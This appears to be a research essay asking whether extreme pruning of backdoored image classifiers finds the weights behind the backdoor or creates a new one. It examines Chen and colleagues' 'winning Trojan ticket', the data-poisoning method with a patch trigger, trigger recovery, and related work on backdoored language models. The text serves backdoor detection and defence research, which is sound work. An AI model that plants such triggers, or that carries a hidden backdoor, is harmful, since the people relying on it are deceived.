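# Does Pruning Find Backdoor Circuits or Create Them?

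## Backdoors, pruning, and what it means to locate a behaviour in weights

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the network behaves normally, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. Backdoors are a threat because many people use networks that somebody else trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers one user who sends a network design to an outside company and gets back trained weights, and another who downloads a trained network from a public collection.

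Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small image classifier has a few hundred thousand of them, and nobody can identify a behaviour by reading through them. One way to look for the weights behind a backdoor is pruning, which means deleting weights until few remain and checking which behaviours survive. If the pruned network still sends triggered images to the attacker's chosen label, that does not prove that the remaining weights produced the backdoor in the full network. The choice of which weights to delete also shapes what a network does, so a search with enough freedom might assemble a backdoor from weights that did not produce one before pruning.

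### How an attacker plants a backdoor

*Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) planted backdoors in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. It poisoned 500 of those images, or 1%, using a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in the upper right corner. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker pastes the patch onto each of the 500 images, changes its label to a chosen target class, and then trains the network in the ordinary way. The network learns from the clean images to tell the ten classes apart, and from the poisoned ones that the patch means the target class, whatever else is in the picture.

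The attacker never decides which weights will detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues pictured a simple backdoored system in which one network classifies the image, a second detects the trigger, and a final layer chooses between their outputs. An attacker who must deliver a network with a fixed architecture cannot add a second network, so training has to fit the trigger detector into the existing weights. The detector may end up in a few weights of its own or be spread across weights that are also used for ordinary recognition.

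Clean accuracy, also called standard accuracy, is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. A network that classifies 9,200 of 10,000 test images correctly, and assigns 9,900 of them to the target class once the patch is added, has a clean accuracy of 92% and an ASR of 99%. A user who checks only clean accuracy will miss the backdoor, because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger.

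Clean accuracy and ASR both have baselines that matter once pruning starts to damage the network. With ten equally common classes, guessing gives a clean accuracy of about 10%. A healthy network without a backdoor also has an ASR near 10% if the test set includes the target class, since a tenth of the patched images belong to that class. A network so damaged that it assigns every image to the target class has an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%. High ASR with chance-level clean accuracy can therefore mean either that the network still detects the patch or that it gives the same answer for every image. Counting how many unpatched images the network assigns to the target class distinguishes the two cases.

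### Three ways to choose which weights stay

A mask *m* is a list with one entry per weight, zero to delete the weight and one to keep it. In the notation of *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018), a network with weights *θ* computes *f*(*x*; *θ*) on an input *x*, and the masked network computes *f*(*x*; *m* ⊙ *θ*), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The full network is called the dense network, and the kept weights together with the mask form a subnetwork. *NeuroSurgeon* (2023), a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, defines a subnetwork as any subset of weights and a circuit as a portion of the model that performs some function. A network with 270,000 weights has 2 to the power 270,000 possible masks, so the method of choosing one matters a great deal.

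Magnitude pruning ranks the weights by absolute value, often within each layer, and deletes the smallest. In its one-step form, it leaves the surviving weights exactly as they were in the dense network, and the procedure uses no information about the trigger. Its weakness for locating a behaviour is that a weight's size is only a rough proxy for what the weight does.

Iterative magnitude pruning repeats the deletion with training in between:

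1. Start from random weights and train the network.
2. Delete a fraction of the smallest surviving weights, often 20%.
3. Reset the survivors to the values they had before training.
4. Train the smaller network, and go back to step 2.

Pruning 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves about 11% of the original weights after ten rounds and about one in 800 after thirty. Chen and colleagues used this loop, except that they kept the trained values after the last deletion instead of resetting them.

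The loop changes the values of the weights as well as removing some of them. A weight that survives thirty rounds has been trained thirty times, alongside fewer and fewer others, and its final value may be one it never had in the dense network. If the training data contain poisoned images, every round also trains the backdoor into the remaining weights again. A very sparse network that responds to the trigger at the end has certainly learned the backdoor, but this doesn't establish that the original dense network's backdoor was in the same weights. That inference depends on how closely the later rounds of training resemble the first.

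Deleting weights may itself have some of the effect of training. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that masking is a form of training. They reason that a weight that ends up small has often been moving towards zero, so setting it to zero moves it further in the same direction.

Learning a mask means optimising it on a chosen task while the weights stay fixed. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) give each weight an adjustable score that sets its probability of being kept, initially 0.9. They repeatedly sample a binary mask from the scores, run the masked network on the task, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to reduce the error. A penalty on the scores removes weights the task does not need. At the end, they keep every weight with a probability above one half. The masks are binary because a fractional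 mask could also change the function by rescaling weights.

To look for a backdoor this way, one makes the backdoor the task. With *x*′ for an image that carries the trigger and *t* for the target class, the search minimises

error of *f*(*x*′; *m* ⊙ *θ*) against *t* + *α* × (penalty for keeping weights),

where *α* sets how hard the search pushes for a small subnetwork. Every kept weight has its original value, which is an advantage over iterative pruning. But the search has the behaviour as its explicit goal, and it has as many scores to adjust as the network has weights. That the masked network then responds to the trigger is to some extent only a sign that the optimiser worked. Csordás and colleagues write that the trained mask "reveals the module" responsible for the task. The word "reveals" assumes that the module was there beforehand, and the existence of supermasks, masks that lift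 an untrained network with random weights well above chance, is a reason not to grant that without a check.

### What the localization claim asserts

The claim at issue is that the dense network computes its backdoor in the weights that the mask keeps. This claim is based on a high attack success rate after pruning, which is measured on the sparse network, not the dense one.

Claims about a pruned network are easy to confuse with claims about the original network. Chen and colleagues used the name "winning Trojan ticket" for a very sparse subnetwork with a high attack success rate (ASR) and near-chance clean accuracy, and concluded that the backdoor is "mostly encoded by the sparse pattern". Taken literally, that conclusion describes only the pruned network. But they also say their method *locates* a subnetwork that *preserves* the backdoor information, which is a claim about the original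 network too.

The kept weights are sufficient for the behaviour if they produce it on their own, meaning *f*(*x*; *m* ⊙ *θ*) has a high ASR. They are necessary if the dense network loses the behaviour without them, meaning the ASR collapses in *f*(*x*; (1 − *m*) ⊙ *θ*), where the mask is reversed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on small parts of language models, once removing everything except the part and once removing only the part. They removed a unit by freezing it at its average activity. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, which can be a harsher change, so the two kinds of removal may give different results.

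Tests of sufficiency and necessity can both mislead. Under the definitions in *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a part counts as sufficient even if it needs some minimal extra subnetwork to work. This is reasonable, since a trigger detector is no use without a path to the output, but it gives the experimenter more to choose. Weights can pass a necessity test just because every task uses them, so that deleting them ruins the backdoor along with everything else. The attack success rate therefore has to fall while clean accuracy holds up. Weights that do carry the backdoor can also fail the test if the network has a second route that takes over.

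A toy example shows how much sufficiency can differ from localization. Three weights in a network, A = +3, B = −3 and C = +6, respond to the trigger, and the network predicts the target class whenever their sum exceeds 2.

| Weights left in place | Sum on a triggered image | Target class wins? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (dense network) | 6 | yes |
| A only | 3 | yes |
| B and C (A deleted) | 3 | yes |
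| C only | 6 | yes |
| A and B (C deleted) | 0 | no |

Weights A and C are each sufficient for the backdoor, but C is also necessary, whereas deleting A leaves the backdoor intact. A learned mask that must keep one weight and make the trigger work could keep either. Magnitude pruning would keep C because it is the largest, but the largest weights in a real network aren't guaranteed to be the ones that matter for the trigger.

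### Three readings of a sparse subnetwork with a backdoor

Suppose someone prunes a backdoored network to a tiny remnant that still responds to the trigger. On the localization reading, the dense network's backdoor runs through the kept weights, and the mask removed the rest. In the toy case, the mask kept C.

On the dormant reading, the kept weights could produce the backdoor, but the dense network does not use them to do so. The mask kept A, whose effect B cancels in the full network, where C produces the backdoor. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a similar problem in a related method, where researchers overwrite part of a model's internal activity and observe the output. It shows that the output can change as if they had altered the feature they were studying, when the overwriting has instead activated a "dormant parallel pathway".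 The evaluation in *BadEngram* (2026), a backdoor attack on language models with a separate memory component, makes a related distinction. It trains only some parameters to test which components can learn the backdoor, and intervenes on the finished model to test which computations are needed to express it.

On the construction reading, the search created the backdoor. Without C, the toy network has no backdoor, because A and B sum to zero and the trigger has no effect. A mask that deletes B leaves +3, so the trigger now makes the target class win. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises the same worry about weight-sparse language models, that pruning can "find" circuits that were not really in the original model. Some other methods learn which part of a model's internal state to copy from one input to another, and Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect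 Is It?*, ask whether the effect these methods measure comes from the network or from the objective used to train the method.

The dormant and construction readings are hard to separate, because any subnetwork a search finds was in some weak sense already available in the dense weights. A practical test is whether the poisoning put it there. If the same search finds an equally good subnetwork in a network that never saw the trigger, the search created it. If the search succeeds only in backdoored networks, yet deleting the kept weights leaves the dense network's backdoor intact, the dormant reading is the better guess, though a backdoor with two working routes would give the same result. Different readings may also apply to different parts of a mask. Among a few hundred kept weights, some may carry the dense network's backdoor, while the search added others to fill the gaps.

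### Why it matters which reading is right

Detecting a backdoor requires the least from pruning. Chen and colleagues, for instance, used the sparse remnant to reconstruct the trigger and the target class. The remnant only has to differ reliably between backdoored and clean networks, and it may do so even if the dense network never uses the remnant's weights. But if pruning creates backdoors rather than finding them, detection becomes unreliable, because a search that can build a backdoor in any network will also flag clean ones.

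Explaining how the network turns a patch into a wrong label requires the localization reading, or something close to it. Otherwise, a careful account of how A responds to the trigger would be true of the remnant but would misdescribe the network people run.

A mistake does the most harm when the goal is removal. An owner who sees A produce the backdoor on its own and then deletes A still has a backdoored network, but now believes it is safe. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a similar case in small language models. The method compares a suspect model's weights with those of a trusted original and can often identify a word-piece of the trigger phrase without running the suspect model. But restoring every weight the method reads to its original value leaves the backdoor working. Khilar therefore calls what the method finds a correlate of the trigger,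 not its mechanism. This is enough for an auditor who wants to know the phrase, but it doesn't help remove the backdoor.

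## The experiments in which backdoors survived extreme pruning

Chen and colleagues provide the main experimental case for using pruning to isolate a backdoor. Earlier defences tried to destroy the backdoor by pruning neurons that seemed to carry it, and one then fine-tuned the network on clean images. Chen and colleagues objected that users often have no images they know to be clean, and that fine-tuning on clean images makes it hard to tell what the pruning did by itself. They therefore pruned using only the training set, which might be poisoned, and no knowledge of the attack.

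### Networks, attacks and the pruning loop

The experiments used four image classifier designs (ResNet-20s, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and DenseNet-100) and mainly three datasets: CIFAR-10, the similar 100-class CIFAR-100, and Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine classes. Most of the detail concerns ResNet-20s, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set).

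In the basic attack, Chen and colleagues patched and relabelled 1% of the training images, using either a grey patch or a coloured one, which they call the RGB trigger. On Restricted ImageNet the patch measured 64 by 64 pixels. They also tried a clean-label attack, which is harder to notice by looking through the data because it changes no labels. This attack slightly alters images of the target class so that their ordinary features become unreliable, then adds the patch, and the network learns to rely on the patch. Chen and colleagues give 1% as the poisoning rate for both attacks, but their appendix describes altering every image in the target class, which on CIFAR-10 would be 10% of the training set.

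They ran iterative magnitude pruning on the poisoned data, deleting 20% of the surviving weights per round and resetting the others to their values at epoch 3. By epoch 3 the network has already seen every poisoned image three times, so the reset does not return it to a state from before the attack. They skipped the reset after the final deletion, so their "Trojan ticket" is a network that finished training and then lost a fifth of its remaining weights.

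They compared each ticket with a copy that they trained for ten more steps on the poisoned data, leaving the mask unchanged. With batches of 128 images, ten steps cover 1,280 images, of which about 13 carry the trigger. They reasoned that the ticket and its fine-tuned copy should behave alike unless the network had a backdoor. They chose ten steps after running the comparison ten times at each of several step counts and finding that seven or more steps were enough.

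### A ticket of about 135 weights

Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) both stayed close to those of the dense network until about 90% of the weights had been pruned. So ordinary amounts of pruning do not remove this kind of backdoor.

Past that point, clean accuracy dropped much faster than the ASR. Chen and colleagues write on their project page that both then fell to a fairly low level, until at one particular sparsity the ASR "surges" while clean accuracy stays low. The subnetwork at that sparsity is the winning Trojan ticket. For ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with the RGB trigger, it has an ASR of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of 11.38%.

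Chen and colleagues describe this ticket as having "0.05% sparsity". This must mean that 0.05% of the weights remain, since they say elsewhere that the winning tickets have lost more than 99% of their weights. This reading also fits the pruning loop, because deleting 20% of the remaining weights thirty-four times leaves 0.051%.

They give no parameter count, but one can calculate it if ResNet-20s is the standard ResNet-20 for CIFAR images. That network has nineteen layers of 3-by-3 filters, with 16, 32 or 64 filters per layer, and a final layer of 640 weights. The total is about 268,000 weights, so the ticket has about 135. For the grey patch, the peak came at more than 99.97% sparsity, which leaves at most about 80 weights.

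The design also has roughly 1,400 batch normalisation parameters, which rescale and shift the output of each filter. Pruning software commonly leaves these alone, and Chen and colleagues do not say whether theirs did. If it did, the figure of 135 undercounts the trained numbers in the remnant by a factor of about ten. The remnant would still be a tiny fraction of the network, but it would be wrong to assume that the 135 values contain the whole backdoor.

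The surge is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the ticket "preserves" the backdoor. Each mask in the sequence contains all the later ones, so just before the peak the network had every weight position in the winning ticket, plus some more, yet its ASR was low. Something about the last deletions, or the retraining between them, brought the behaviour back. The deletions may have uncovered the effect of the remaining weights, as deleting weight B uncovers the effect of weight A in the toy network, or the sparse network may have learned the trigger afresh.

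### The Trojan score

Someone who inspects a suspect network can't plot its ASR, because they don't know the trigger. Chen and colleagues therefore wanted a number that peaks at the same sparsity as the ASR and needs only the training set. They took it from linear mode connectivity, a way of asking whether the straight line between two sets of weights passes through networks that perform badly. Write *E*(*φ*) for the training error of a network with weights *φ*, *φ*₁ for the ticket, and *φ*₂ for the same ticket after ten steps of fine-tuning. The Trojan score is

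*S* = max over *α* in [0, 1] of *E*(*α* *φ*₁ + (1 − *α*) *φ*₂) − [*E*(*φ*₁) + *E*(*φ*₂)] / 2.

The score is the highest error anywhere on the line between the two networks, minus the average of the errors at the two ends. For example, if the ticket misclassifies 89% of the training images, its fine-tuned copy 79%, and the worst mixture of the two 92%, the average at the ends is 84% and the score is 8 percentage points.

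Chen and colleagues expect a score of zero when there is no backdoor, because the ticket, its copy and the networks between them should then have about the same error. They report that the score peaks at extreme sparsity in all their attacks, datasets and network designs, and this peak identifies the winning ticket.

But the formula doesn't involve triggers. The line includes its ends, so the maximum is never lower than the larger of the two end errors, and the score is always at least half the difference between them. In the example, even a perfectly smooth line from 89% to 79% would give a score of 5. Any very sparse network that improves quickly when training resumes will therefore have a positive score, and a network that has just lost a fifth of its last few hundred weights may well improve quickly, whether or not it has a backdoor.

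The failures that Chen and colleagues report are consistent with this. They ran the method with ten random seeds on clean data, where there is no backdoor to find, and in two runs the score wrongly indicated a peak. With the clean-label attack, the method failed to locate the winning ticket in three of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to estimate either rate well. The confidence interval for two failures in ten runs extends from about 3% to 56%.

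### Recovering the trigger from the remnant

Chen and colleagues also used the ticket to reconstruct the attacker's patch. They adapted Neural Cleanse, an earlier method that searches for the smallest pattern that pushes a network towards a given class. For a base image *x*, a pattern *δ* and a stencil *z* that marks where the pattern goes, the altered image is

*x*′ = (1 − *z*) ⊙ *x* + *z* ⊙ *δ*.

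For each class in turn, the search adjusts *z* and *δ* until the network assigns the altered images to that class, with a penalty that keeps the stencil small and the pattern smooth. Because a backdoor acts as a shortcut, the true target class should need an unusually small pattern, so the method guesses that the class with the smallest pattern is the target. By default, Chen and colleagues used 100 images of random noise as the base images, so the user needs no real photographs, which is why the paper's title includes the phrase "for free".

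They ran this search on both the dense backdoored network and the winning ticket. They then trimmed the pattern for the guessed class to the size of the real patch, stamped it on the test images and measured the ASR.

| Network, data and trigger | Dense: right class? | Dense: pattern size | Dense: ASR | Ticket: pattern size | Ticket: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10, grey | yes | 196.8 | 71.4% | 68.0 | 91.2% |
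| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10, RGB | yes | 78.7 | 48.0% | 29.8 | 99.6% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10, clean-label | yes | 48.6 | 9.6% | 14.0 | 99.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, RGB | yes | 83.3 | 33.6% | 15.0 | 100.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, RGB | no | 77.5 | 13.0% | 10.55 | 81.8% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10, RGB | yes | 6.4 | 13.7% | 67.8 | 66.9% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-100, RGB | yes | 149.9 | 13.8% | 132.7 | 98.7% |
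| ResNet-18, Restricted ImageNet, RGB | no | 13.9 | 9.8% | 193.1 | 98.7% |

The ticket gave the right class in every row, and its pattern always had the higher ASR. The advantage held when Chen and colleagues moved the patch to the bottom left corner, where the dense network gave the wrong class and the ticket's pattern reached 86.7%. It also held with real photographs as base images. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images, the ASR rose from 54.02% with the dense network to 98.89% with the ticket. On YouTube Face, which has 1,283 classes, it rose from 6.23% with the wrong class to 67.03% with the right one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, both networks reached 100%.

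Pattern size is less consistent. Chen and colleagues write that the ticket needs the smallest pattern among the dense and sparse networks they compared. In their DenseNet-100 result, however, the dense network's pattern for the same class is about a tenth as large as the ticket's. That smaller pattern has an ASR of only 13.7%, so a small pattern on random noise does not always work on photographs.

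A small recovered pattern with a high ASR need not be the planted trigger. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used WaNet, an attack whose trigger is spread across the whole image, with the attack's added noise switched off. The ticket still yielded a pattern of size 28.5 with an ASR of 96.71%. A small patch can't be a copy of a trigger that covers the whole image, so the search had found a different pattern that makes this network predict the target class. Language models have a similar problem. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover the planted triggers. Three gradient-based search methods never found one and instead produced general-purpose strings that made the models misbehave. Testing candidate words and ranking them by ASR found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had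 added the true trigger to the list of about 24,000 random candidates.

### What the controls can support

One clear strength of the search as evidence for discovery is that magnitude pruning ignores the trigger, so it did not build the ticket to produce the target class. Yet the ticket repeatedly gave the right target class, including on a dataset with over a thousand classes, which chance can't explain.

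Chen and colleagues also ran the procedure on a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and no class stood out. The pattern sizes for the ten classes ranged from 240 to 476 on the ticket, and the smallest was about a fifth below the median. On the dense clean network, the smallest was nearly half the median. So the pruning did not create a shortcut to any class in this network, which would have been an obvious way for the method to produce a false positive.

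This control can't show whether the tickets inherited their backdoor from the dense network or acquired it during retraining inside the loop. Unlike in the main experiment, the dense network has no backdoor and the retraining data contain no triggers, so the tickets would lack a backdoor under either explanation. Distinguishing the two requires an experiment that varies the network and the retraining data separately.

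Iterative pruning, one-shot magnitude pruning and the SNIP method all produced winning tickets, but random pruning did not. Chen and colleagues take this failure as support for the idea that the right sparsity captures information about the backdoor. The comparison is rather unfair at this level of sparsity, though. The first layer of ResNet-20 has 432 weights, so keeping a random 0.05% of the network leaves that layer with 0.2 weights on average. About four times in five it has none, and nothing in the image can reach the output. Magnitude pruning can keep weights in a small layer if they are large. A fairer random control would keep the same number of weights in each layer as the winning ticket and shuffle their positions.

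The result also depends on the pruning rate. Deleting 10% or 20% of the remaining weights per round gave winning tickets, but deleting 40% did not, which Chen and colleagues attribute to 40% being too aggressive to keep the backdoor information. Fifteen rounds at 40% leave 0.047% of the weights, almost the same number as in the main ticket. If the ticket were simply the dense network's backdoor with everything else removed, it would be a little surprising for the pruning rate to matter this much when about 130 weights remain either way. It would be less surprising if the dense network's largest weights were a poor guide to its backdoor and gradual pruning corrected for that, but then retraining would be making the correction.

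### A network that gives one answer to everything

The winning ticket's attack success rate of 94.49% and clean accuracy of 11.38% are close to the 100% and 10% of a network that always answers the target class. A network that detects the patch but gives one other class to all unpatched images would also score 100% and 10%, so these two measures don't distinguish between the two networks.

| Behaviour on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | ASR | Unpatched images assigned to the target class |
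|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers the target class | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Detects the patch, otherwise always answers one other class | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Winning ticket of Chen and colleagues | 11.38% | 94.49% | not reported |

The last column would settle the matter, and Chen and colleagues do not give it for the ticket.

The clean accuracy of 11.38% and attack success rate of 94.49% rule out a constant output, which would score exactly 100% on attack success and, because the CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, exactly 10% on clean accuracy. They don't rule out a network that ignores the patch. If a network gave the same answers with and without the patch and assigned 94.49% of all images to the target class, its clean accuracy could be anywhere from about 4.5% to 15.5%, depending on which images make up the remainder. The reported 11.38% is well within that range.

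As far as the ticket's own error goes, the Trojan score can't distinguish the two behaviours either. If the 500 poisoned images come evenly from all ten classes, relabelling leaves the target class with 5,450 training images and every other class with 4,950. A network that always answers the target class gets 5,450 images right. The patch detector that gives one fixed answer for everything else gets 4,950 clean images and the 500 poisoned ones right, also 5,450.

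These counts suggest why a badly damaged network might favour the target class. The basic attack makes that class the most common label by 500 images. A network too damaged to use the image can still learn how common each label is, and its best guess is then the target class. The poisoning could therefore produce a high ASR even if the network has no trigger detector.

I would not put much weight on this explanation by itself.

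The clean-label attack leaves the class sizes equal, and the ticket still found the target class. Random pruning also counts against the label-frequency explanation. A randomly pruned network that has lost its first layer would learn only label frequencies, so if it went through the same retraining, it too should have predicted the target class every time. Chen and colleagues report no such result.

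The size of the recovered trigger is better evidence against collapse. If the ticket already assigned every image to the target class, the search would need no pattern, and the penalty would shrink its size towards zero. With the RGB trigger, the pattern has a size of 29.8 when the search starts from noise, 28.3 when it starts from ten clean images and 40.4 from a hundred. In the appendix, Chen and colleagues measure size by adding up the entries of the stencil, and on that scale the real patch has a size of 25. The figures for clean images matter more, because a network could collapse on photographs and still react differently to noise. The search stops early to save time, so a longer search might have found a smaller pattern. Even so, total collapse looks unlikely for this ticket. Partial collapse remains possible, in which the ticket assigns many unpatched images to the target class and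 adding the patch moves most of the others into it.

### Which network scored the recovered triggers

The ticket's pattern had an ASR of 99.6% and the dense network's pattern had an ASR of 48.0%, but the meaning of this gap depends on which network Chen and colleagues used to measure ASR. If they stamped both patterns on test images and ran them all through the dense network, the ticket's pattern triggered the original backdoor more reliably. If they tested each pattern on the network it came from, they were comparing attacks on two different networks, one damaged by pruning and one intact.

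Chen and colleagues write only that they stamp the pattern on the test images and calculate the ASR. In their published instructions for the code, the trigger-recovery script takes the data and a single model file. This suggests that they used the same network to recover the trigger and to measure the ASR, although the script could load a second network not named on the command line.

Some rows of the appendix suggest the same thing. Chen and colleagues also recovered patterns from sparse subnetworks with low clean accuracy and a low ASR. With the RGB trigger on ResNet-20s, one such subnetwork gave the wrong target class, and its pattern had an ASR of 58.5%. On Restricted ImageNet, the pattern for another wrong class had an ASR of 99.6%. If these figures count images classified as the guessed class, scoring on the dense network would mean that a pattern from a badly damaged subnetwork made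 the dense network predict an arbitrary class more reliably than the dense network's own pattern triggered its actual backdoor. It is much easier to believe that the patterns were scored on the damaged subnetworks.

Success on the dense network would rule out collapse and, to that extent, favour discovery. It would not show that the dense network uses the ticket's weights. Two networks trained on the same poisoned images both learn to respond to the same patch, so a good copy of the patch recovered from either should work on the other.

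### Thirty-three rounds of retraining

By the time the loop reaches 0.05%, the network has had far more poisoned training than the dense network. The dense network trains on 500 poisoned images for 200 epochs, or 100,000 presentations. The 33 retraining rounds before the final deletion add more than three million. The last of these rounds, with only about 170 weights left, set the ticket's final values.

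The experiment therefore compares a dense network with a very small network that started from some of the same initial values and then learned the same poisoned task, rather than with a part of the dense network itself. A patch that always appears in the same corner and always means the same class is about the easiest thing in the training set to learn, and much easier than telling ten kinds of object apart. A network with 170 weights would be expected to learn the patch and fail at the objects, regardless of where the backdoor is in the dense network.

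Resetting to epoch 3 partly addresses the concern that the final ticket may not reflect the dense network. Research on linear mode connectivity has found that sparse networks from this kind of loop can end up linearly connected to one another despite different random noise in training, which suggests that they reach related solutions. If the sparse networks also stayed close to the dense solution at every round, the final ticket could be a fair guide to it. This is plausible at 80% or 90% sparsity, where the network still behaves like the dense one. It is less plausible at 99.95%, where the network can no longer do the ordinary task and the ASR has fallen and recovered during pruning.

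### "Mostly encoded by the sparse pattern"

Chen and colleagues locate the backdoor in the sparse pattern (the mask) because fine-tuning the winning ticket for ten steps lowered its attack success rate.

The experiment points to the opposite conclusion. The ticket and its fine-tuned copy have the same mask and differ only in the values of their weights, so if the ASR drops when the values change, the effect depends on the values. Chen and colleagues also report that winning tickets usually lie in sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the error steeply, which again suggests that the particular values matter.

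They may have meant only that pruning makes the effect show up and further training hides it, and their results fit that weaker claim. Showing that the pattern of kept positions holds the backdoor would require keeping the mask and replacing the values, for example with fresh random ones. In other settings, masks can carry information from training, so the stronger claim is reasonable, but the ten-step comparison doesn't test it.

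Both kinds of network could lose their ASR during this fine-tuning. A few steps on mostly clean images could disturb a real patch detector, since only about 13 of the 1,280 images would reinforce it. If the ticket instead mostly predicted the target class regardless of the image, fine-tuning would push strongly against that prediction, because it is wrong for 89% of the training set.

### One-shot pruning and SNIP

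The most promising result for the localization claim, which Chen and colleagues mention only briefly, is that one-shot magnitude pruning also gave winning tickets. This method trains the dense network once and deletes all the unwanted weights in one step. If they measured those tickets straight after the deletion, as they did with the loop, then every kept weight had its value from the dense network. The ticket would be a part of that network, and the retraining objection would not apply. The objection about a single answer would apply with more force, because deleting 99.95% of a network at once damages it so badly that its output may hardly vary. However, many pruning studies retrain the network after one-shot pruning, and Chen and colleagues do not specify whether they did.

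SNIP raises a different problem because it usually prunes a network before training. It estimates from a small batch of data how much the error would change without each weight, deletes the weights that matter least, and then trains what is left. A ticket made this way learns the trigger as a sparse network from the start, so there is no earlier backdoor for pruning to find. One can also apply SNIP's scores to a trained network, and the appendix does not make clear which Chen and colleagues did. If they followed the usual order, SNIP's success is evidence for the construction reading, because training on poisoned data would have created the backdoor. It would then show that a very sparse network can learn a backdoor on its own, which is little evidence of where the backdoor is in the dense network.

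### Later work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the winning Trojan ticket between 2023 and 2026, so the figures above depend on one group's code. That code includes a pretrained ResNet-20 with the RGB trigger, which should make the missing count of unpatched images easy to obtain.

The closest later work is a benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, which covers language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. It uses different models, triggers and attacks, so it is not a replication, but it has two controls that the 2022 experiments lacked. Hughes and colleagues report the ASR with and without the trigger, which shows whether a model misbehaves on everything. They also train a matched clean model for each configuration on the same data minus the poisoned examples. They then study curvature, meaning how sharply a model's error responds to changes in its parameters,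 and report that attacks succeed partly by suppressing some parameters. If backdoors in image classifiers work similarly, pruning could switch on a behaviour by removing the weights that suppressed it. A high ASR in the pruned model would then be a poor guide to which weights produced the behaviour before pruning.

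## Theorems on what deleting weights can compute

How easily pruning can produce a behaviour that the dense network lacked is partly a mathematical question. Since 2020, researchers have proved theorems about what deleting weights alone can do in untrained networks. For any given smaller network, a wide enough network with random weights contains a subnetwork that computes almost the same function. Researchers call such a subnetwork a "strong" lottery ticket because, unlike the lottery tickets of Frankle and Carbin, it works without further training.

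### Counting subnetworks

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) gives a short argument for why such subnetworks should exist. Take a large random network and a trained network that does some task well. Let *q* be the probability that a given subnetwork of the random network has weights close enough to the trained ones to do the task equally well, which is tiny but not zero. If the random network has *S* subnetworks, the probability that all of them fail is about (1 − *q*)^*S*, which approaches zero as *S* grows.

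Each extra weight doubles *S*, so the chance that no subnetwork works falls quickly. Suppose *q* is one in 10³⁰. A network with 100 weights has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subnetworks, and the formula gives a 28% chance that none of them works. A network with 110 weights has about a thousand times as many subnetworks, and the chance of failure is about e^−1300, which is effectively zero.

The formula wrongly treats the subnetworks as independent. Two masks that differ in one entry share all their other weights and compute nearly the same function, so if one fails, the other probably fails too. For example, if every weight leading to the target class were zero or negative, and the units feeding it never output negative numbers, no mask could lift that class's score above zero. Ramanujan and colleagues offered the argument as intuition for networks of unlimited width, whereas a proof has to show how to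 build a subnetwork that works.

### Building a wanted weight out of random ones

Suppose the trained network has a connection of weight 0.62 between two units, and the random network has a layer of extra units between the same two points. Each extra unit provides a route whose strength is the product of its incoming and outgoing random weights, and the strengths of all open routes add up. A mask can close any route by deleting one of its weights, so choosing a mask means choosing which products to add.

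Say there are six routes, with strengths 0.81, −0.44, 0.27, −0.13, 0.52 and −0.70. Keeping the first, fifth and sixth gives 0.81 + 0.52 − 0.70 = 0.63, which is within 0.01 of the wanted weight. The result is worse if the mask has to keep fewer routes:

| Routes kept | Possible choices | Best sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

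The same six numbers can also approximate other target weights. They have 64 subsets, including the empty one, and every value between −0.5 and 0.5 is within 0.06 of the sum of at least one subset.

In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) used the simpler method of keeping routes that are each close to the target weight. Getting within *ε* of the target this way takes about 1/*ε* random routes, or about 100 for an error of 0.01. In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM*, Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) instead kept sets of routes whose weights add up to nearly the target. Each new route adds one candidate to the first method but doubles the number of possible sums, so the number of routes the second method needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/*ε*. George Lueker published a theorem in 1998 showing that this works for random numbers, and for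 all target values in a range at once.

The units between the endpoints are usually ReLUs, which pass positive inputs on and output zero for negative ones, so a single route carries only inputs of one sign. Both proofs therefore keep separate routes for positive and negative inputs. These units also form an extra layer for each layer of the imitated network, so the random network in both theorems is twice as deep.

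### The two theorems of 2020

In both theorems, the random weights are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the inputs have length at most 1. Each theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the random network contains a subnetwork whose output is within *ε* of the target network's output on every such input. The target network is the network being imitated and is unrelated to an attacker's target class. The table gives the conditions for a target network with *l* layers of width *d*.

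| | Malach and colleagues | Pensia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the random network | polynomial, about *d*⁵*l*²/*ε*² | *C* · *d* · log(*d*²*l* / min(*ε*, *δ*)), for a constant *C* |
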